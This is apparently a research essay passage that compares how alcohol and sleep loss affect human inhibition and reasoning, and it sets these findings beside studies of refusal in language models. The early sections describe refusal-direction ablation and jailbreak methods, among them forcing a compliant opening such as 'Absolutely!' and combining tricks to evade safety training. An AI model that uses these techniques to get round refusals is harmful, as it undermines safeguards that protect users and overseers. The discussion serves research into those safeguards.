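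Anthropic's findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku challenge the comparison in a different way. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch them off. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the familiarity features during the question about Batkin, the model made up an answer, such as chess.

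In this circuit, the model declines by default, and inhibiting that default lets it answer. The basal ganglia work in a similar way, holding back movement until the direct pathway releases it. Damage to the inhibitory part of such a circuit should therefore make a model decline more. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features during the question about Jordan, the model did sometimes express uncertainty.

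But the circuit concerns unknown facts, not harmful requests. The researchers also had to use activations far above their natural levels, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism. The default seems to depend on later training, since the same model guessed that Batkin played pickleball when the text was not laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals for known and unknown names in a pretrained model. The same signals affect refusals in its chat version, so later training apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

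The same may be true of harmful requests. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found features for particular dangers, such as hacking, that responded mostly to text like that used in pretraining. These fed into more general features for harmful requests, which appeared mainly in conversations. The study hypothesizes that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of harm, and that later training connects them to refusal. If so, the added-layer view is right that later training adds something, but it mostly adds connections between things the model had already learned.

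### Refusal as the result of reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, so they don't have to settle on a refusal in the first few words. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four such models nearly 2,000 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five pieces of reasoning, then five replies after each piece. In all four models, replies that followed the same piece of reasoning varied less than replies that followed different pieces, which indicates that the reasoning influenced the replies.

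In one small model, the first sentence of its reasoning could determine whether it refused. Given an identity-theft request, it refused in all 15 attempts when its reasoning began by saying that "someone is asking me how" to do it, but almost always complied when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. The model had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, and may have copied the larger model's opening phrases along with what usually followed them. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome developed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in size.

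Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from ordinary chat models with little harm to their reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same method worked less reliably on reasoning models and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A model that solved 80% of problems, for example, would solve only 64% after a 20% loss. Part of the damage may come from an imprecise direction, whose removal also removes other information. Even so, refusal and reasoning were less separable in these four reasoning models, which weakens the resemblance to a drunk person who has lost restraint but can still reason.

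### Accidental and deliberate disturbance

Alcohol and sleep loss have temporary effects on the whole brain, regardless of which effects a person wants. Many attacks on refusal, by contrast, exist because someone tried a large number of methods and kept the ones that worked. Choosing attacks this way can make refusal look more fragile than reasoning even when it isn't.

Suppose we test 1,000 random changes to a network, which on average lower both its refusal rate and its reasoning score by 10 percentage points, and that the two losses vary independently and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who picks the change that lowers refusals the most relative to reasoning should expect refusals to fall by about 21 points and reasoning not to fall at all. A pharmacologist who screened 1,000 drugs this way might well find one that made people talk more freely without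 affecting their puzzle scores, but that result would not show what a typical drug does to the brain.

The contrast isn't absolute. Brain injury is often permanent even though it is indiscriminate, and a deliberately deceptive prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work in which models further trained on harmless tasks such as mathematics produced reasoning that justified complying with harmful requests. Accidents like this, or random noise in the network, are more comparable to alcohol than an attack is.

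Deceptive prompts also succeed for reasons that have no clear human counterpart. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces their success to two weaknesses in training. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker may tell the model to start its reply with "Absolutely!". The model obeys because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, the model is much less likely to refuse.

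The people in Steele and Southwick's review also felt pressure both to act and to hold back. But alcohol changes how a person responds to the same situation, whereas an attacker changes the situation and leaves the model as it was. A sober person persuaded by a con artist would therefore be a closer comparison than a drunk person.

Wei and colleagues call the other weakness mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to carry out a request in a form it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to fit the patterns in its examples too closely, and proposes that an attacker can get past it by combining tricks that would each fail alone. People's scruples are not usually so tied to wording. A bilingual person who won't explain in English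 how to poison a neighbour will normally refuse in French too, and a few drinks are unlikely to make them comply in only one language.

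## Does alcohol impair inhibition more than reasoning?

Far more experiments have measured how alcohol affects people's ability to stop a response than how it affects their reasoning, and most of the stopping experiments compared stopping a response with making one. They can show that alcohol affects inhibition more than ordinary responses, as Fillmore and Vogel-Sprott proposed, but people who fit that pattern might still reason badly.

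### Stopping compared with going

Mulvihill and colleagues (1997), in *Alcohol and the Ability to Inhibit Behavior in Men and Women*, trained 24 men and 24 women to press a key at a go signal and to hold back if a stop signal followed. A third then drank alcohol, a third drank a placebo and the rest drank nothing. The doses were 0.62 grams per kilogram of body weight for men and 0.54 for women, which gave both sexes the same blood alcohol level. No reward or penalty depended on stopping. Alcohol made people stop less often but did not significantly slow their responses to the go signal. Performance in the other two groups did not change.

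Vogel-Sprott was part of the team, and the theory she published with Fillmore two years later requires this result. But with 16 people in each group, a comparison had only a little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a slowing of half a standard deviation, so alcohol may well have slowed go responses too.

Fillmore and Cecile Marczinski later used a cued go/no-go task, in which a shape shown before each signal usually predicts whether to press. After a cue for pressing, people prepare to press and must withhold that response if a no-go signal appears. In *Alcohol impairment of behavior in men and women*, 12 men and 12 women did this task after 0.65 grams of alcohol per kilogram and after a placebo. Some researchers have since suggested that alcohol impairs men's inhibition more than women's, though Mulvihill and colleagues found no such difference. According to Nikolaou and colleagues,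 doses of 0.45 to 0.65 grams per kilogram increased failures to withhold in several experiments with the cued task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own experiment, in which alcohol lengthened the SSRT, allows a closer comparison because they also tested everyone three days before the drinking session. These are the average times in milliseconds for the 13 people in each group:

| Group | SSRT, before → after drinking | Go response, before → after drinking |
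|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 257 → 242 | 520 → 498 |
| 0.4 g/kg | 274 → 280 | 526 → 505 |
| 0.8 g/kg | 278 → 301 | 528 → 517 |

After the drinks, the high-dose group took 59 ms (about 1.5 standard deviations) longer to stop than the placebo group, but 21 ms of that gap was there before anyone drank. The remaining 38 ms is about one standard deviation, though with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the high dose slowed go responses by only 11 ms, or about 2% of the normal response time. Stopping slowed by about 14%, so a uniform slowing of all responses does not explain the result.

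Other experiments have found that alcohol also makes people worse at responding when they should. In *Alcohol effects on behavioral control* (2007), 101 moderate to heavy drinkers did a task with go and stop signals, and those given alcohol responded correctly to fewer go signals. They may have been missing both kinds of signal, in which case their failures to stop need not come from an impaired ability to stop.

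### As blood alcohol falls

Blood alcohol rises after a drink, peaks and then falls over several hours. People are often less impaired while it is falling than they were at the same level while it was rising, which researchers call acute tolerance. In *Acute tolerance to alcohol effects on inhibitory and activational mechanisms* (2005), Fillmore, Marczinski and Bowman asked whether the ability to respond and the ability to hold back a response recover together. *Tolerance to the impairing effects of alcohol on the inhibition and activation* (2010) reports that inhibition recovers more slowly over the course of a single dose. As blood alcohol falls, a drinker may respond at normal speed but still have trouble holding back.

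If one ability returns before the other, that is stronger evidence of a selective effect than a single test at peak intoxication. The same people do the same task at the same blood alcohol level, so differences between groups or tests cannot explain the gap. If alcohol simply slowed everything, both abilities should return together.

But a single weakened control signal could still produce the lag. In the earlier arithmetic, alcohol cut the control signal from 3 to 2, which raised failures to withhold a habitual keypress from 16% to 50%. If the signal has recovered halfway, to 2.5, people still fail to withhold on 31% of trials, about twice the sober rate. They make errors only 0.6% of the time when no habit opposes the response, so an experimenter would probably conclude that the ability to respond had recovered and the ability to stop had not.

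Ruling out this explanation would require evidence that stopping gets worse while going improves. Bartholow, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *Alcohol effects on response inhibition*, came close to finding that. They tested 216 young adults sober and again one to three weeks later, after alcohol, a placebo or no special drink. Alcohol lengthened the SSRT only while blood alcohol was falling. Some participants did the tasks only during the fall, so the researchers could separate this effect from that of repeated testing. If going recovers while blood alcohol falls, a single process that helps both abilities can't explain both changes. But the evidence that going recovers comes from other experiments, and at least one later study found no recovery in either going or stopping.

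Lapses of attention may also cause the lag. *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change* describes a simple reaction-time test that people repeated for three hours after drinking. Alcohol slowed their average response at 45, 90 and 120 minutes but not detectably at 180 minutes, when their response times were still unusually variable. Someone whose average speed is normal but whose attention occasionally drifts would seem to have recovered on go trials but would still miss some stop signals.

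### Why stop-signal experiments disagree

The cued go/no-go task has given consistent results, but nearly half of the experiments with the stop-signal task found no significant overall effect of alcohol, according to Liu and colleagues. Some researchers found slower stopping after only 0.4 grams per kilogram, while others found no slowing after 0.8 grams or at a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. Liu and colleagues compared the positive and negative studies and found no reliable difference in dose, participants' sex or drinking habits, or task design.

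The timing of the test may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, which had 106 participants, alcohol did not slow stopping. Women who drank alcohol stopped faster than women given a placebo (216 ms versus 242 ms), which Liu and colleagues attributed to unusually slow stopping among the women given the placebo. Participants had a third drink between the two tasks, and their average breath alcohol rose from 0.034% to 0.044% over the session. Nikolaou and colleagues' low-dose group had a similar average level, but it fell from 0.059% before the scan to 0.035% after it, and this group stopped more slowly than the placebo group. That fits Bartholow and colleagues' finding, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

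Liu and colleagues also measured intentional inhibition, in which people decide for themselves to stop. Participants used a mouse to follow a bottle drifting across a screen and could stop whenever they felt the urge during a 20-second window. Those who drank alcohol were about 32% less likely to stop at any given moment. The placebo group stopped about as often as the people who drank water, so believing they had drunk alcohol does not seem to be the cause.

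This could be a failure of restraint that ordinary stopping tasks miss, but the rewards offer another explanation. Participants who kept following the bottle always earned 60 points, while those who stopped earned between 2 and 50 points and a lottery ticket. The drinkers may have preferred the larger immediate reward or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, concentrated on the bottle and thought less about stopping. A stop-signal task doesn't offer this choice of rewards, so a failure to stop is easier to interpret.

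### How habit changes the effect

In *Acute Alcohol Effects on Response Inhibition Depend on Response Automatization* (Bensmann, Zink and colleagues, 2020), thirty young men took a go/no-go test both sober and drunk. On the drinking day they drank an average of 282 millilitres of vodka within half an hour. About 90 minutes after they finished, their breath alcohol was about 0.10%. They saw digits from 1 to 9 and had to press a key for every digit except 3. The researchers varied how often 3 appeared, with eight go trials for every no-go trial in the first block, equal numbers in the second, and eight no-go trials for every go trial in the third.

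| Go trials for each no-go trial | False alarms, sober | False alarms, drunk | Slowing of go responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28% | 40% | 33 ms |
| 1 | 15% | 23% | 26 ms |
| 1/8 | about 2% | about 2% | 65 ms |

Alcohol increased false alarms only when participants pressed often enough to form a habit. The increase was 11 percentage points in the first block and 8 in the second, which was not a significant difference. As a ratio, the increase was slightly larger in the second block. In the third block, participants made so few mistakes that a small effect of alcohol would have been hard to detect.

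The last column of the table is harder to explain on the separate-mechanism view. In the third block, where not pressing was the habit and pressing was the exception, alcohol slowed pressing the most. Alcohol apparently made it harder to do whatever was unusual, whether holding back or acting. A weaker control signal would have this effect, but damage to a separate inhibitory mechanism should not slow a keypress. However, Bensmann and colleagues designed the experiment to study inhibition, and part of the extra slowing may come from the drinkers' drowsiness during a long run of trials with little to do.

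*How low working memory demands and reduced anticipatory attentional gating* also links failures of inhibition at high doses to tasks that demand little working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. People may respond automatically in such tasks, which leaves them with more to inhibit. Drunk people might then do worse on an easy test of inhibition than on a harder one.

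Results with distracting information are less clear. In Riedel and colleagues' counting task, alcohol slowed all responses, by 17 ms, but did not increase interference. Conflict itself slowed responses by 49 ms. The data were 3.5 times as probable if alcohol had no effect on interference as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect, but the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect much smaller than 0.58 standard deviations. Riedel and colleagues suggest that counting may have become automatic, so the digits interfered less.

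Bartholow and colleagues likewise found that alcohol did not affect interference in response times in their Stroop task, but drinkers made more mistakes when the word and colour conflicted. The same drinkers did worse on an antisaccade task, whether their blood alcohol was rising or falling. In this task, a person has to look away from something that suddenly appears. In *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, both a low and a high dose led to more glances in the wrong direction, but only the high dose delayed correct ones. People have a strong habit of looking towards sudden movement, which may be why this test detects the effects of alcohol more consistently than the Stroop task.

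### Working memory and planning

No meta-analysis seems to have directly compared alcohol's effects on inhibition, working memory, planning and reasoning. The closest is *Effects of acute alcohol administration on working memory* (2022), which combined 32 studies with 1,629 participants. It found that alcohol reduced working memory by 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 0.39). The matrix puzzles used to test reasoning depend on working memory, though the two abilities are distinct.

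The loss grew with the dose, by about 0.13 standard deviations for each additional 0.04 percentage points of blood alcohol, which is half the driving limit. At roughly 0.11%, the level in Nikolaou and colleagues' high-dose group, the expected loss would be about 0.45 standard deviations. Stopping in that group worsened by about twice as much, but the margin of error includes 0.45.

Among the working memory tests, the largest loss was 0.62 standard deviations, on a task in which people must point to a different picture each time and remember which ones they have already chosen. The reviewers conclude that alcohol mainly affects tasks that require people to update or rearrange information. They contrast these with the Sternberg task, in which people only have to remember whether an item was on a short list, because alcohol's effect on it was not significant. But the estimated loss on the Sternberg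 task was 0.27, almost the same as the significant loss of 0.29 on a standard test of updating, so the difference in significance may reflect only the amount of data.

A similar problem affects the disagreement over stop-signal results. In the working memory review, 72% of the individual comparisons found no significant effect, but the combined effect was clear. Alcohol can therefore impair an ability even if most small experiments don't detect it. Only about half of the stop-signal experiments found no significant effect, so stopping may be more sensitive to alcohol than working memory. But this comparison is crude because the experiments differed in size and dose, and researchers may be more likely to publish a study of inhibition if it finds an impairment.

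The measured effect of alcohol also depends heavily on the comparison group. The effect on working memory was 0.53 standard deviations in studies that compared drinkers with people who had no alcohol and expected none, but only 0.23 in studies with a placebo. Someone who compared an inhibition study without a placebo to a reasoning study with one could easily mistake a difference in study design for a selective loss of inhibition.

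Practice can also hide an impairment. Cofresí (2021) found that drinkers updated working memory no worse than they had when sober, and slightly better once their blood alcohol was falling. But people who had not drunk improved more. Cofresí suggests that alcohol may therefore interfere most with tasks that are still unfamiliar. Reasoning tests consist of unfamiliar problems, so results from well-practised memory tasks could understate alcohol's effect on reasoning.

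Planning tests are closer to reasoning, since people have to work out a sequence of moves before making the first one. *The effects of alcohol on short-term memory, working memory* (2023), a review, reports that deliberation times and response inhibition seem to suffer, though this may reflect a change in thinking time rather than worse performance. It adds that most studies have not separated short-term memory, working memory and other abilities. A lower planning score could also be a sign of poor inhibition, because a person who starts moving pieces too soon may fail even if they could have found the solution.

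### Creative problem solving

Some studies have found that alcohol improves problem solving. In *Uncorking the muse* (2012), Jarosz, Colflesh and Wiley compared sober people with drinkers whose blood alcohol level was about 0.075%. Participants saw sets of three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and had to find a fourth word that goes with each, here "cheese". Drinkers solved more of these, took less time, and more often said the answer came to them suddenly. In *Creativity on tap?* (2017), Benedek and colleagues found a similar benefit among 70 people at only about 0.03%. In the same experiment, drinkers did worse on a test of executive control, and alcohol made no difference when they had to think of many original ideas.

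These results suggest that moderate drinking does not damage every kind of thinking, but they provide little evidence about reasoning in general. In word problems like these, people often get stuck on an obvious but wrong association, and Jarosz and colleagues think that weaker control of attention helps them move on. A matrix puzzle requires people to keep track of a rule and check it against each row, so the same loss of control could easily make it harder.

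The improvement rules out a very simple version of the general-weakening view, in which alcohol reduces a single resource and every mental task benefits from having more of it. Proponents could defend a more careful version in which strong control can interfere with some tasks, but they would then have to specify in advance which ones.

### Measuring both in the same people

A few experiments have measured both inhibition and thinking or knowledge in the same drinkers. In *Acute alcohol decreases performance of an instrumental response to avoid aversive consequences*, participants learned that one signal meant a loud noise was coming, which they could prevent by pressing the space bar, and that another meant no noise was coming. Alcohol impaired their stopping and increased their errors on a go/no-go task, but they still knew what the signals meant. However, remembering two signals is much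 easier than cancelling a keypress, so the difference may be due to difficulty alone. Drinkers also pressed less than the placebo group when the noise was coming, which would be surprising if alcohol simply made people more likely to act.

*Deficits in episodic future thinking following acute alcohol consumption* reports nearly the opposite pattern in 61 people who had alcohol and 63 who had a placebo. Drinkers were worse at imagining future events in detail, but did not differ significantly on a test of inhibitory control. They still scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on that test, similar to the average loss in placebo-controlled studies of working memory. The experiment may therefore have missed a real loss of inhibition, and it does not clearly show that alcohol can impair thinking without impairing inhibition.

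Neither experiment matched its tests for difficulty. To do that, researchers would first need to find reasoning problems and stopping trials on which sober people succeed equally often, say 70% of the time, and check that the scores are equally reliable and equally spread out. Half of the reasoning problems should have a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball problem, and half should not, with both kinds equally hard for sober people. Each session would need new problems, because alcohol seems to reduce the benefit of practice.

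The same people would then take all the tests on a placebo and at two or more steady blood alcohol levels, for example 0.04% and 0.08%, and again as the level fell. An infusion like Riedel and colleagues' would keep the levels steady. On some trials, participants should press an extra key in response to a signal similar to the stop signal, so that the researchers could tell whether they were missing signals or failing to stop after noticing them. The researchers would also have to measure ordinary response speed, to check whether alcohol slowed all responses equally.

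If alcohol damages a separate stopping mechanism first, stopping should decline more than reasoning, and reasoning should decline about as much on problems with a tempting wrong answer as on problems without one. If alcohol weakens control in general, stopping and reasoning on the tempting problems should both decline more than reasoning on the others. Equal declines on all three measures would suggest that earlier signs of selective impairment came from tests of unequal difficulty.

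Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most in this field. It would need about 120 participants, each tested both drunk and sober, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between how much alcohol impairs stopping and how much it impairs reasoning. This assumes that the two impairments have a correlation of 0.3 across people.

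## Does sleep loss impair inhibition more than reasoning?

People who have missed a night's sleep can become worse at withholding a response while still responding to most of the signals they should. In *The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation and Recovery Sleep on Cognitive Performance*, Drummond (2006) reports an experiment, conducted with Martin Paulus and Susan Tapert, in which 38 young adults stayed awake for about 64 hours. They took a short go/no-go test while rested and again after about 23, 31 and 55 hours awake. They had to press a key for three shapes and do nothing for a fourth, which was easy to confuse with the others because it was the same size as one and had the same outline as another.

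False alarms rose at all three tests during sleep deprivation, but missed go signals did not rise significantly until 55 hours awake. Go responses were slower from 31 hours, so participants were not simply sacrificing accuracy for speed. The experiment had no control group that repeated the test after normal sleep, but rested people in a pilot study gave fewer false alarms the second time, so practice probably made the measured effect of sleep loss smaller.

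Fillmore and Vogel-Sprott predicted this pattern for alcohol, but the no-go half of the test was harder than the go half. Rested people in the pilot study responded to about 99% of go signals and wrongly pressed on about 10% of no-go signals. A general weakening could therefore show first on the no-go signals, as in the earlier example of margins.

Lian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Functional Connectivity of Brain Networks in the Alpha Band*, found a less selective loss in 25 men who had been awake for 36 hours. Measured in standard deviations of the change across participants, false alarms rose by 0.84, but responses to go signals also became less frequent, by 0.63, and slower, by 0.48. With only 25 participants, the difference between 0.84 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance. In some other experiments, sleep-deprived people missed more go signals but did not clearly give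 more false alarms.

### Attention compared with reasoning

None of these experiments measured reasoning. Lim and Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. These are some of the average losses, in standard deviations:

| Ability | Loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
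| Simple attention, lapses | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Simple attention, speed | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Working memory, accuracy | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| Complex attention, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Complex attention, speed | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| Reasoning, accuracy | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |

Tests of simple attention only require people to notice a signal and respond. The best known is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which participants watch a screen for ten minutes and press a key whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. A lapse is a missing response or a very slow one, usually one that takes more than half a second. Tests of complex attention include the go/no-go and Stroop tasks, and tasks in which people choose between two keys.

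Reasoning therefore seems to suffer less than the group of abilities that includes inhibition. But simple attention suffers most, even though tests of it don't require inhibition. On these figures, someone who has been up all night keeps most of their reasoning but loses attention first, which could make their inhibition worse.

The estimate of a small loss for reasoning is uncertain. Lim and Dinges had only 12 results for it and caution that they may have missed a real effect. The category also included vocabulary and other tests of stored knowledge, which sleep loss should hardly affect. In one experiment with matrix puzzles, 16 people scored 0.92 standard deviations lower after a night awake, but in another, 24 people scored 0.20 higher. On a test in which people judge whether a sentence correctly describes the order of two letters, two experiments found losses of more than 1.2 standard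 deviations and two others found none.

Many of the effects in the meta-analysis are exactly zero, probably because some articles reported only that a difference was not significant. That would make the averages too small. Lim and Dinges recorded no effect on accuracy in Drummond's experiment, although false alarms had risen.

Timing is another problem, because people can recover from a lapse of attention during a self-paced puzzle but not during a fast go/no-go test. Lim and Dinges measured only accuracy for reasoning, so they would not have detected any time lost to lapses.

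*Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* reports both scores and response times for what appears to be a test of abstract reasoning. After a night without sleep, participants got as many problems right as before (17.2 versus 17.0) and answered faster, in 1.7 seconds instead of 2.1. Their average response on the vigilance test slowed from 286 to 316 ms. Practice may explain the faster answers, but in this study at least, sleep loss impaired simple attention without impairing reasoning.

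Other demanding abilities hold up less well without sleep. Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, combined studies in which people learned new material after at least one night without sleep, and found that their memory for it was 0.62 standard deviations worse. They also found signs that researchers had published positive results selectively, so the true effect may be smaller.

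### Are executive functions especially vulnerable?

Executive functions, which include inhibition, switching between tasks and updating working memory, direct other mental processes. The sleep researchers Yvonne Harrison and Jim Horne proposed that sleep loss impairs these functions in particular because they depend on the prefrontal cortex. On this view, a sleepless night resembles a temporary frontal injury. Lim and Dinges describe an experiment in which Harrison, Horne and a colleague found that 36 hours awake impaired response inhibition, verbal fluency and memory for when things happened, but not recognition of things seen before.

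In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, Lo, Groeger and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in 36 people who each spent two 12-day periods in the laboratory. For seven nights, participants had ten hours in bed per night in one period and six hours in the other. Each time, they then stayed awake for about 40 hours. The researchers measured executive functions with a task in which people judge whether each item in a series matches the one that came one, two or three places earlier. The three-back version makes the greatest executive demands, so if the idea was right, performance on it should have declined most.

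Sleep loss had similar effects on all three versions of the task. On the second day without sleep, three-back accuracy was still about 90% of its level the day before, but speed on the slowest tenth of vigilance responses had fallen by half. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because guessing alone gives half the maximum accuracy score and lapses show most clearly in the slowest responses. But attention still suffered more when the researchers measured the effects relative to how much people's scores vary.

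One of the attention tests Lo and colleagues used was close to a go/no-go task, though they did not set out to measure response inhibition. Participants responded to nearly every item in a rapid sequence but had to hold back when a rare target appeared. Scores fell after sleep loss, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of sustained attention. Drummond interpreted a similar result as a loss of inhibition, so errors on this kind of test can support either view.

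Tucker, Whitney and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Dissociated Components of Executive Functioning*, tried to separate executive from basic processes within a single task. They kept 12 people awake for 51 hours and compared them with 11 who slept. In the Sternberg task, people memorize a list and then decide whether an item was on it. They take longer when the list is longer, and the extra time per item measures how efficiently they search their memory. The rest of the response time reflects other processes, such as seeing the item and pressing the key.

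Sleepless participants did worse on the memory task overall, but they searched their memory and resisted interference from earlier lists as well as before. They also did better on a test of verbal fluency, which is hard to reconcile with Harrison and Horne's result. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate impairment. Friedman and Miyake also found that resisting interference from old memories was unrelated to stopping a response, so this result is little evidence about whether sleep loss impairs stopping.

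Holding, Ingre and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast for distraction in a much larger experiment, *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*. They randomly assigned 182 people to a night with or without sleep, then gave them two-minute tests on their phones. Sleep loss impaired attention, arithmetic and memory, but had no detectable effect on Stroop test scores. If inhibition in the broad sense failed first, Stroop scores should have fallen before arithmetic scores. Riedel and colleagues likewise found that alcohol slowed people's responses without making them more distractible.

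Poor attention may not explain all the effects of sleep loss, however. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* modelled each response as a build-up of evidence until there is enough to act. After a night without sleep, evidence built up more slowly only in the more demanding task, in which people had to choose between responses. If poor alertness were the only cause, the simpler task should have shown the same slowing.

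### Stopping one movement or all of them

Stop-signal experiments have produced conflicting results for sleep loss, as they have for alcohol. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues review three. Zhao and colleagues found a longer SSRT after 24 hours awake, while Kusztor and colleagues found no robust change after total sleep deprivation, although participants responded correctly to fewer go signals. Van Peer and colleagues also found no robust change when they compared three nights of five hours' sleep with three nights of eight. Lapses could explain some of this disagreement, because they lengthen the estimated SSRT.

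In their own experiment, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had participants lift their fingers to stop two rising bars at a line. Participants were slower to cancel the lift of one finger after spending two hours or no time in bed, but four hours in bed had no clear effect.

The data for stopping one finger were 140 times as probable if sleep affected performance as if it did not. For stopping both fingers, the ratio was 1.55, which is too close to 1 to support either conclusion. The experiment therefore does not show that sleep loss leaves intact the ability to stop everything at once. Stopping one finger also demands more attention, which could explain the larger effect even if the stopping mechanism is undamaged.

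The go trials suggest that the problem was at least partly lapses, with participants occasionally failing to respond properly but otherwise moving as quickly as usual. They made fewer correct go responses after no sleep than after any amount of sleep, but the responses they did make were not measurably slower. Recordings from the finger muscles also showed no delay in starting the movement.

In half of the blocks, participants received an uncomfortable electric shock if they failed to stop or if their response missed the line by more than 50 ms. This threat improved stopping. The researchers had expected it to make stopping worse, particularly after sleep loss, because earlier brain scans had shown stronger emotional reactions in people who had missed a night's sleep. Participants also responded slightly later on go trials under threat, so they may have waited to make stopping easier.

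The threat of shocks helped participants stop about equally after every amount of sleep. The data were nearly eight times as probable if sleep did not change the threat's effect on stopping as if it did. Low motivation therefore probably doesn't explain why sleepless participants were worse at stopping one finger, since they were still worse when they had a reason to try harder. But this experiment is a poor guide to why tired people snap at each other, because the shocks gave participants an immediate reason for restraint.

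Smaller amounts of lost sleep have mixed effects. According to *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*, one night with three hours in bed impaired vigilance, inhibition and working memory, but not task switching. In *Executive functioning is preserved in healthy young adults under acute sleep restriction*, Schaedler, Santos and colleagues (2018) found no significant impairment on go/no-go, Stroop or gambling tests in people who slept about three hours less than usual. Their groups had only 13 to 18 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

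### Lapses and local sleep

Experiments have found that sleep-deprived people slow down even between microsleeps, brief periods in which brain activity looks like sleep and the person stops responding. Researchers had earlier attributed most effects of sleep loss to microsleeps and thought that people performed almost normally in between. Microsleeps also can't explain a rise in false alarms, because someone who is briefly asleep does not press the key.

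Suppose a rested person responds to 99% of go signals and gives false alarms on 10% of no-go signals. If they sleep through a tenth of the trials, both rates fall, to about 89% and 9%. If they instead stay awake but press without identifying the shape on a tenth of the trials, they still respond to 99% of go signals, but their false alarms rise to 19%. Drummond's early results look more like the second case, in which the person keeps pressing out of habit but sometimes fails to check whether they should.

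Sleep loss could impair inhibition more than reasoning through local sleep, in which part of the brain briefly behaves as if asleep while the rest stays awake. In *Local sleep in awake rats* (2011), Vyazovskiy and colleagues recorded brain activity in rats kept awake past their usual bedtime. Small groups of nerve cells in the cortex fell silent for a moment, as they do in deep sleep, while the rats were active with their eyes open. This happened more often the longer the rats stayed awake. When it happened in the motor cortex just before a rat reached for a sugar pellet, the rat was more likely to miss.

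In *Selective neuronal lapses precede human cognitive lapses following sleep deprivation* (2017), Nir and colleagues report a similar finding in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Before unusually slow responses, nerve cells reacted to pictures more weakly and later than usual. This suggests that a lapse can begin with a failure to process the picture, before the person has anything to inhibit.

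If local sleep were most common in the prefrontal cortex, people might fail to suppress habits while the areas for seeing and moving worked normally. *The Mind After Midnight* reports that the slow brain waves that indicate a need for sleep build up most over this region after sleep deprivation. This evidence is indirect because it does not show that frontal cells were silent at the moment of a false alarm. Reasoning also depends on the prefrontal cortex, so the same interruptions should impair it. It may seem unimpaired only because people have time to recover from them.

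Researchers could test this by putting reasoning under the same time pressure as stopping. They might show a simple problem for a second, remove it, and require an immediate answer. If sleep loss then impaired reasoning as much as stopping, reasoning would have seemed spared only because it was tested without time pressure. If sleep loss still impaired reasoning less, there would be better evidence that inhibition is especially vulnerable.

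### Mental fatigue without sleep loss

After a long day of hard decisions, people can feel they have less self-control even if they slept well. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates gave up sooner on impossible puzzles.

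Two large replications suggest that a few minutes of self-control do little to weaken it afterwards, at least in tasks like these. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues tested more than 2,000 people in 23 laboratories. Some participants first did a task that required them to withhold a practised response, and then everyone took a test with distracting information. The first task worsened performance on the test by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of 0.06 standard deviations from about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories.

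Longer effort may be different. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity and changes in aggressivity and punishment* (2024), Ordali and colleagues had one group do tasks that demanded self-control for 45 minutes, and another do similar tasks that demanded less of it. The first group then showed more slow, sleep-like waves over frontal brain areas and behaved more aggressively in games played for money.

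This result links mental fatigue to local sleep, but it doesn't establish that fatigue impairs inhibition before it impairs reasoning. Someone who can still stop a response may choose a more aggressive strategy because they are irritated or no longer want to think about the other player. The researchers would need to add a stopping task and matched reasoning problems to tell these explanations apart. This is also a single study, and an appealing early result in the field has already failed to hold up.

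### Hours awake and blood alcohol

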